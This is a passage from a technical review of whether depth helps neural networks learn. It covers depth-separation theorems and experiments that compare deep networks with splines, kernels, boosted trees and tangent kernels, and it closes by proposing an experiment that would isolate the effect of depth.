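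The theorem's bound on the number of examples is far larger than this count. With the example's parameters, it is about d^10 examples per layer, apart from logarithms. For d = 64 the bound is about 3 × 10²¹, which exceeds the number of possible inputs, and it is smaller than the number of possible inputs only from d = 128.

### Why constant depth fails

Ren, Wang and Lee also prove that no network of constant depth can approximate these functions, under conditions on its activations and weights. At least a third of a deep quadratic function's variance comes from products of √d or more inputs. A polynomial of degree below √d contains no such products, and its terms are uncorrelated with them, so its mean squared error is at least a third of the function's variance.

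The proof must still show that a constant-depth network is close to a low-degree polynomial. It does this by replacing every activation with a polynomial that approximates it. A polynomial of degree roughly proportional to an interval's length can approximate a smooth activation such as tanh extremely well on that interval. If the weight matrices are not too large, the weighted sum entering each unit nearly always stays in an interval whose length is a power of log d.

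The degrees multiply from layer to layer. With polynomials of degree 10, a network with three hidden layers becomes a polynomial of degree 1,000, which is less than √d once d exceeds a million. A network with log₂ d = 20 hidden layers becomes a polynomial of degree 10²⁰, and the argument no longer restricts it. This is why the theorem separates constant from logarithmic depth. The polynomials grow very quickly outside their intervals, and the proof handles the rare inputs that fall there by giving the earlier layers wider intervals.

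The squared error of a constant-depth network is therefore at least 1/16, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. This holds for "sufficiently large" d, and the proof needs d to be enormous. With all constants set to 1, its bound on the polynomial's degree is (log d)^12 for one hidden layer, which is below √d only when d exceeds about 10⁴⁹. For two hidden layers, d must exceed about 10³⁴⁸. A sharper proof might lower these thresholds a great deal.

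The conditions exclude ReLU because its kink makes it hard to approximate by polynomials. On an interval, the approximation error shrinks only in proportion to 1/degree. The proof adds up the errors of polynomially many units, so each error must be polynomially small, which for ReLU would require a degree that grows like a power of d. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) satisfy the conditions.

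The limit on the weights matters even more. Each weight matrix may stretch a vector by at most a factor of d^c, where c has to be below 0.002 for one hidden layer and smaller still for more. Without this limit, the lower bound is false. A unit with a cosine activation can compute a product of any number of ±1 inputs, since

x₁x₂⋯x_k = cos(πk/2 − (π/2)(x₁ + … + x_k)).

Ren, Wang and Lee use such units to convert their trained network into a standard one. But a single hidden layer of d − 1 cosine units, one for each product, also represents a deep quadratic function exactly. Its weight matrix stretches some vectors by a factor of about 2.2√d, or 18 for 64 inputs, while the matrices of the converted deep network stretch no vector by more than a factor of 5. A shallow ReLU network with about 450 units can also represent the 64-input function, again with larger weights than the converted deep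 network.

The theorem shows that depth replaces large weights, but not that shallow networks need many more units. It also leaves open whether gradient descent could find the large weights in a shallow network. Nichani and colleagues' lower bound is stronger in that it allows weights of any polynomial size, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Extending such a bound to deeper networks may be difficult. Safran and Lee cite Vardi and colleagues, who identify a barrier to proving separations beyond depth 4 when the target is easy to compute and not too steep.

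### Targets without an easy part

Ren, Wang and Lee show that their theorem for deep networks also covers more familiar functions, such as the addressing function, in which a few inputs form an address and the output is the input stored there. With three address inputs and eight stored ones, this function is a sum of 64 products, each with a coefficient of size 1/8. No product has more than four factors, and in general the maximum number of factors grows only like log d. The lower bound does not apply to products this short, so the theorem shows no advantage over constant depth for this function.

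The theorems for deep networks also require signals from the lowest level to reach the output, because the methods cannot start learning without them. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that networks with a standard, symmetric structure cannot learn a staircase that lacks its lowest steps and so begins with a product of many inputs. Dandi and colleagues give the sign of a product of three hidden features as a target that violates their conditions. They expect reusing examples to help with some such targets, as it does for functions with a high information exponent.

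Training layer by layer also requires that each layer can learn its own part cleanly. Ren, Dandi and colleagues state this as a condition, along with a detectable signal and features that later layers can reuse. Allen-Zhu and Li's targets don't meet it, because a first layer trained alone would keep an error of size α that the second layer might not be able to correct. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof needs both layers to learn at the same time. Their follow-up extends joint training to deeper networks, but with what Ren, Dandi and colleagues describe as a highly specialised algorithm. For ordinary joint training, the evidence consists mostly of simulations, such as those of Dandi and colleagues and the staircase experiment.

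The inputs are also special. Gaussian or uniform ±1 inputs have independent coordinates, unlike pixels and words. Strings in random hierarchy models can have strong dependencies, but they come from an artificial grammar with exact rules.

These restrictions limit what gradient descent could achieve on Schmidt-Hieber's composite functions. The product of 32 inputs out of 64 is a tree of smooth functions of two variables, so the empirical risk minimiser learns it at a fast rate. If the relevant 32 inputs are unknown, there are 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that noisy gradient descent on networks of polynomial size cannot learn such products efficiently when their length grows with d and the inputs are uniform. These proofs show that, for some composite functions, the computation needed for such training must grow faster than any power of d, but they do not settle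 whether gradient descent can reach the composite rate for fixed d and large n.

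## What experiments comparing deep, shallow and kernel learners show

The theorems in favour of depth mostly concern artificial inputs and unusual training methods. Experiments can use real data and ordinary training, but they compare whole learners. A deep network may differ from its competitor in how many layers it has, whether training changes its features, how its units connect to the inputs, and how carefully it was tuned. Most published comparisons change several of these at once.

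### Simulated regression against adaptive splines

Eckle and Schmidt-Hieber (2018), in *A comparison of deep networks with ReLU activation function and linear spline-type methods*, compared deep networks with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a stronger competitor than most of the theorems use. MARS is a classical method that adds up products of hinges such as max(x₁ − t, 0). It is adaptive because a greedy search over the data picks the variables and the breakpoints t. Eckle and Schmidt-Hieber also tested the Faber–Schauder series, a linear estimator that fits a fixed set of triangular waves by least squares.

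A deep ReLU network can provably approximate any sum of M MARS terms to within ε with about M log(M/ε) weights. A network that nearly minimises the sample error therefore has an excess risk at most slightly above that of the best MARS function, plus an estimation term of order M/n, up to logarithmic factors. MARS cannot approximate deep networks as efficiently. To approximate x² to within ε, it needs about ε^(−1/2) terms, while a deep network needs only about log(1/ε) weights.

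The simulations, each with 1,000 examples and 100 repetitions, test whether this saving in size reduces the error. It did not for x² with noise. MARS, the Faber–Schauder series and a network with three hidden layers of five units all had about the same error, because noise contributed more to it than approximation did. Without noise, the network only matched the Faber–Schauder series, and Eckle and Schmidt-Hieber suspect that training rarely found a good minimum. On a sine wave with five cycles, the Faber–Schauder series beat a network with ten hidden layers.

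The network's clearest advantage was on max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). Its error was 2.5 × 10^(−7), compared with 9.9 × 10^(−5) for the Faber–Schauder series and 2.2 × 10^(−4) for MARS. But this network had a single hidden unit, which can represent the target exactly. MARS uses products of hinges in separate coordinates, which cannot exactly reproduce a diagonal kink. With M terms, its error is at least 1/(8(M + 1)) at some point. The result is evidence that learned directions help, but it is not evidence for depth, because the network had only one hidden layer.

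The test of the input dimension included a deep network with 15 hidden layers of ten units. The target was max(x₁² + … + x_d² − d/3, 0), without noise.

| Input dimension d | MARS | Deep network | MARS error divided by network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000015 | 0.0000013 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.00019 | 0.000032 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.0084 | 0.0019 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 3.8 |

At d = 10, the network's error was roughly 5% of the target's variance, and MARS's was roughly 19%. Adding irrelevant inputs, up to 1,000 in total, changed neither error much, so both methods found the ten inputs that mattered.

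The experiment did not include a shallow network, and the deep networks and MARS differed in both function class and fitting algorithm, so it does not show that depth caused the gap. The tuning also differed. MARS had the same limit of 30 terms in every dimension. For the networks, standard starting values often left many units permanently inactive, so Eckle and Schmidt-Hieber changed the starting values, restarted training several times and kept the run with the smallest sample error.

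### Small tables

Kernels have done well against networks on small data sets. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) compared fully connected networks with their tangent kernels on 90 classification tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. The median task has 583 examples and the largest 5,000.

The tangent kernel had the highest average accuracy, 81.95%. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, reached 81.56%, a Gaussian kernel 81.03%, and the better of two kinds of network 81.02%. The tangent kernel's lead over random forests amounts to only about two examples on the median task, and it was more accurate than them on 42 tasks and less accurate on 40. It was more accurate than the network with standard starting weights on 50 tasks and less accurate on 27, but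 the two never differed by more than five percentage points.

The kernels and networks in this comparison differ mainly in whether their features can adapt. For both, Arora and colleagues used held-out data to choose the number of layers, from one to five, so the averages do not show whether more layers helped. They tried 105 settings for the kernel and 20 for each kind of network, which may have favoured the kernel slightly.

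Poor tuning can create a far larger gap. In *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021), the tangent kernel classified 69% of cases correctly on a data set of 106 tissue samples in six classes, while a wide five-layer network classified only 29% correctly. Arora and colleagues found a gap of at most five points in this setting, compared with about 40 here. The network was most likely badly trained, so the result is weak evidence about kernels or depth.

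Since then, the strongest classical competitor on tabular data has been gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *TabArena* (2025), Erickson and colleagues ran 16 models on 51 small and medium-sized tasks, in about 25 million runs. Deep networks built for tables, such as TabM and RealMLP, matched or beat boosted trees, as did foundation models, which are networks trained beforehand on many other tables.

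Boosted trees use the outputs to choose their splits, so they are adaptive, and the networks' tie with them is more informative than a win over a linear estimator would be. But the networks differ from the trees in every respect at once. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists the methods now in the benchmark, all evaluated on the same data splits. They include nearest neighbours and logistic regression but not kernel ridge regression, and no two differ only in depth. The foundation models predict without adjusting any weights to the new table, but they also use information from other data sets, so their accuracy at a given n is not comparable with a rate for a learner that sees only n examples.

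### Images with and without feature learning

A network's own tangent kernel is a useful comparison because it shares the network's architecture and depth. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images in ten classes. The fully connected networks had three layers. The convolutional networks, whose units each process a small patch of the image, had eight. Some of these ended with pooling, which averages the last layer's outputs over all positions in the image.

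The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Basic training" means a small step size and no penalty on the weights. "Tuned training" adds weight decay, larger steps and early stopping.

| Architecture | Network, basic training | Network, tuned training | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 77.5 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.6 | 82.4 | 77.0 |

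The kernel outperformed the fully connected network even after tuning. Without pooling, whether the kernel or the network did better depended on how the network was trained. With pooling, the network did better either way, but rescaling the images to remove correlations between pixels raised the kernel's accuracy to 83.2%, within one or two percentage points of networks trained on the same rescaled images.

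Part of the fully connected network's deficit was random error, because each random start leads to a somewhat different trained network. Averaging the predictions of 64 such networks raised the accuracy to 58.1%, about the same as the kernel's. Arora and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for the kernel's success on small tabular datasets. The fully connected network overtook its kernel, by 69.4% to 61.5%, when both also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images.

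A network that beats its own tangent kernel has not necessarily beaten every kernel method, because the tangent kernel is not always the best kernel. Lee and colleagues found that the kernel obtained by training only the output layer usually did slightly better. They also cite a kernel with no corresponding network that reached 89.8%, although its designers had tuned it on the test images.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, kept the network fixed and varied only the amount of feature learning. Their prediction is

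α [f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)],

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights and α is a number they choose. If α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, and the features barely change. If α is small, the weights have to move far. Geiger and colleagues varied α over eleven orders of magnitude in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. The switch between the two kinds of training happened at an α of about 1/√m, where m is the width.

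Fully connected networks generally had lower test error when their features stayed fixed, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had lower error when they learned features. Feature learning can therefore raise or lower test error. Because α changes neither the architecture nor the depth, varying it isolates the effect of feature learning better than comparing two different methods does.

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, explain why feature learning can hurt. They compare two ways for a shallow ReLU network to fit every example exactly. One has the smallest total absolute weight, as in the variation space, and stands for feature learning. The other has the smallest tangent-kernel norm. The target is a random function of smoothness β on the sphere in d dimensions, without noise. The predicted errors are

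n^(−min(d + 2, 2β)/(d − 1)) with feature learning,

n^(−min(2d, 2β)/(d − 1)) with the tangent kernel.

With ten inputs, feature learning and the kernel improve with data at the same rate as long as β is at most 6. For very smooth targets, ten times as much data divides the error by about 22 with feature learning and by about 167 with the kernel. Petrini and colleagues derive these rates from scaling arguments and check them numerically, but do not fully prove them.

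The cause is sparsity, because minimising the total weight selects at most about n units, each of which adds a kink. This suits a target that varies in few directions, but a target that is smooth in all directions needs units spread evenly over all of them. On benchmark image sets, Petrini and colleagues found that slightly deforming an image changed the kernel's predictions less than the fully connected network's. Small deformations rarely change what a picture shows, so this is a plausible reason the kernel did better, though the theory covers only shallow networks and random targets.

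### How fast the error falls

Which method is more accurate can depend on the sample size. Arora and colleagues also trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, and convolutional tangent kernels of different depths on 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, repeating each size 20 times. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Examples | ResNet-34 | Kernel, 5 layers | Kernel, 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
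| 10 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| 320 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| 640 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 42.6 |
| 1,280 | 49.1 | 47.2 | 48.9 |

The kernel's lead disappeared at 1,280 examples. The network used default settings, but Arora and colleagues reported its best test accuracy at any point in training, which favoured it. The kernels were not derived from ResNet-34, so the methods differ in architecture as well as in feature learning.

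Fitting a curve to the test error over many sample sizes is more informative than comparing learners at a single size. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) fitted such curves for a deep convolutional network and its tangent kernels. The task was to tell dogs from horses in realistic artificial images, with up to 64,000 training examples. Apart from a floor included in the fit, the error fell roughly as n^(−a), where n is the number of training examples.

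| Learner | Dogs and horses, a | House numbers, a |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 0.28 |
| Kernel of infinite width | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| Kernel of the same finite width | 0.185 | 0.19 |

The second task was to decide whether a photographed digit is odd or even. The exponents for dogs and horses mean that, ignoring the error floor, the network needs about 10 times as much data to halve its error and the infinite-width kernel needs about 26 times as much.

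The network's exponent stayed above the kernel's under most changes to its width and training. It was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 with 1,024. It was 0.333 with steps three times as large, 0.262 with steps a tenth as large, and 0.292 without early stopping. But with steps a thousandth of the usual size, it dropped to 0.204, slightly below the kernel's. With 4,000 examples, widening the network first reduced its error and then increased it towards the kernel's, as theory predicts for very wide networks.

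Vyas and colleagues also traced the network's advantage to its features. They fitted the same examples with the trained network's tangent kernel, computed from its final weights, and this kernel performed about as well as the network. Kernels taken from networks trained on a fixed 16,000 or 64,000 images had learning-curve exponents of only about 0.10, so the fast fall in the network's error depends on features that keep improving as n grows.

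Göring and colleagues found that the change in a network's tangent kernel is a poor guide to its error on new data. They also tested other measures of feature learning. One of these, the number of last-layer features that account for 95% of the network's output, did not distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on shuffled labels.

Another measure, the share of a hidden dimension that each input feature has to itself, did distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled labels in the first layer. With 20,000 examples of a staircase function, the test errors were 2 × 10^(−7) for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones. But the measure changed with the scale of the network's output, and interpreting it requires knowing in advance which inputs matter. Experiments on feature learning therefore have to measure error on new data.

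The exponents in the study by Vyas and colleagues support the view that learned features matter, at least for convolutional networks. They provide no evidence on whether a shallower network would learn more slowly, because all three learners in the study are equally deep.

### What convolution builds in

Deep networks earned their reputation on images, and for years nearly all the successful image networks were convolutional. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so a unit in a fully connected first layer has 3,072 weights. A convolutional unit with a 3 × 3 filter takes input from only nine neighbouring pixels and has 27 weights. The filter applies the same 27 weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. Units in later layers depend on larger patches of the image. Each layer of 3 × 3 filters widens the patch by two pixels, so after eight layers it is 17 × 17.

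A convolutional network computes a composite function whose components each take a few neighbouring values. Schmidt-Hieber proved that a deep network can learn a composite function without being told which variables belong together. In a convolutional network, however, the designer supplies that grouping, so the network's success on images shows that the grouping is useful, not that a general deep network could discover it.

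The kernels in the table of Lee and colleagues do not learn features, yet accuracy rises from 58.3% for the fully connected kernel to 77.0% for the convolutional one with pooling. Letting the features adapt in the pooled network adds another 5.4 points. Most of the gain over the fully connected kernel therefore comes from the architecture rather than feature learning, though the convolutional kernels also have more layers.

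Without pooling, weight sharing has no effect on the kernel. It makes a layer's outputs shift when the image shifts, but at infinite width this provably does not change the predictions. The improvement from 58.3% to 66.8% must therefore come from local patches and the extra layers. Pooling adds another ten percentage points by making the output nearly independent of an object's position. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by shifting the test images. Without pooling, a wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrow convolutional network trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly. The network with pooling was the most robust.

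Depth and patch size also increase together. In the experiment on small samples, going from 5 to 14 kernel layers raised accuracy by 1.65 points at 1,280 examples. The features stayed fixed, but if the filters are three pixels wide, the patch grew from 11 to 29 pixels, so the extra accuracy might come from the larger patch.

Arora and colleagues found the opposite effect when the inputs were already good features. They fed the output of the last convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet into kernels of one to six layers, to recognise new kinds of object. Average precision was 50.0 for one layer and 48.0 for six with one positive example per class, and 80.4 and 79.4 with eight. The differences with one example are smaller than the variation between samples, but average precision fell steadily with depth in both cases.

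### An experiment that would isolate depth

Cagnetta and colleagues' comparison of fully connected networks is the closest existing design, though they tested shallow networks only on very short strings. The network that Ren, Dandi and colleagues analyse is less suitable because its architecture already matches the grammar.

A cleaner experiment would train fully connected networks with one, two, four and eight hidden layers on the same samples. The width should be tuned separately for each depth, because an equal number of weights does not make two depths equally flexible, and the shallow network should have as many units as it can use. Each depth should get the same number of tuning trials, scored on held-out data, to choose the step size, starting scale, weight decay and stopping time. Lee and colleagues found that such choices changed one convolutional network's accuracy by 17 points,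 more than the gap between that network and its kernel.

The targets should include a composite function that in theory favours depth, such as the tree with 64 inputs, with some noise in the outputs. They should also include controls on which a second hidden layer should not improve the rate, such as a function with no structure beyond smoothness, a function that depends on only one direction in the input space, and the product of four ±1 inputs, on which a shallow network beat a deep kernel. If the deeper networks also do better on the controls, the likely cause is better tuning or easier training.

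The experiment should report training error as well as test error. In the two-function experiment of Ghorbani and colleagues, networks of every depth had enough data and still failed, so a large test error alone does not show that a learner needs more examples. Better evidence would be a shallow network that fits its training data down to the noise level but still predicts badly on new data. Including the tangent kernel for each depth would show whether extra layers help only when the features can adapt.

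Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would remove the advantage of locality, because the order of the inputs matters to a convolutional network but not to a fully connected network with random starting weights. To study depth within convolutional networks, an experiment could keep the size of the image patch that each output depends on fixed, for instance by comparing eight layers of 3 × 3 filters with one layer of 17 × 17 filters, with the same pooling at the end.

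The sample sizes need to span a wide range. If a deep network's excess risk fell like n^(−2/3) and a shallow one's like n^(−1/2), their ratio would change by a factor of only 1.5 over a tenfold range of n, which a difference in tuning could easily hide. Over a thousandfold range it would change by a factor of 3.2.
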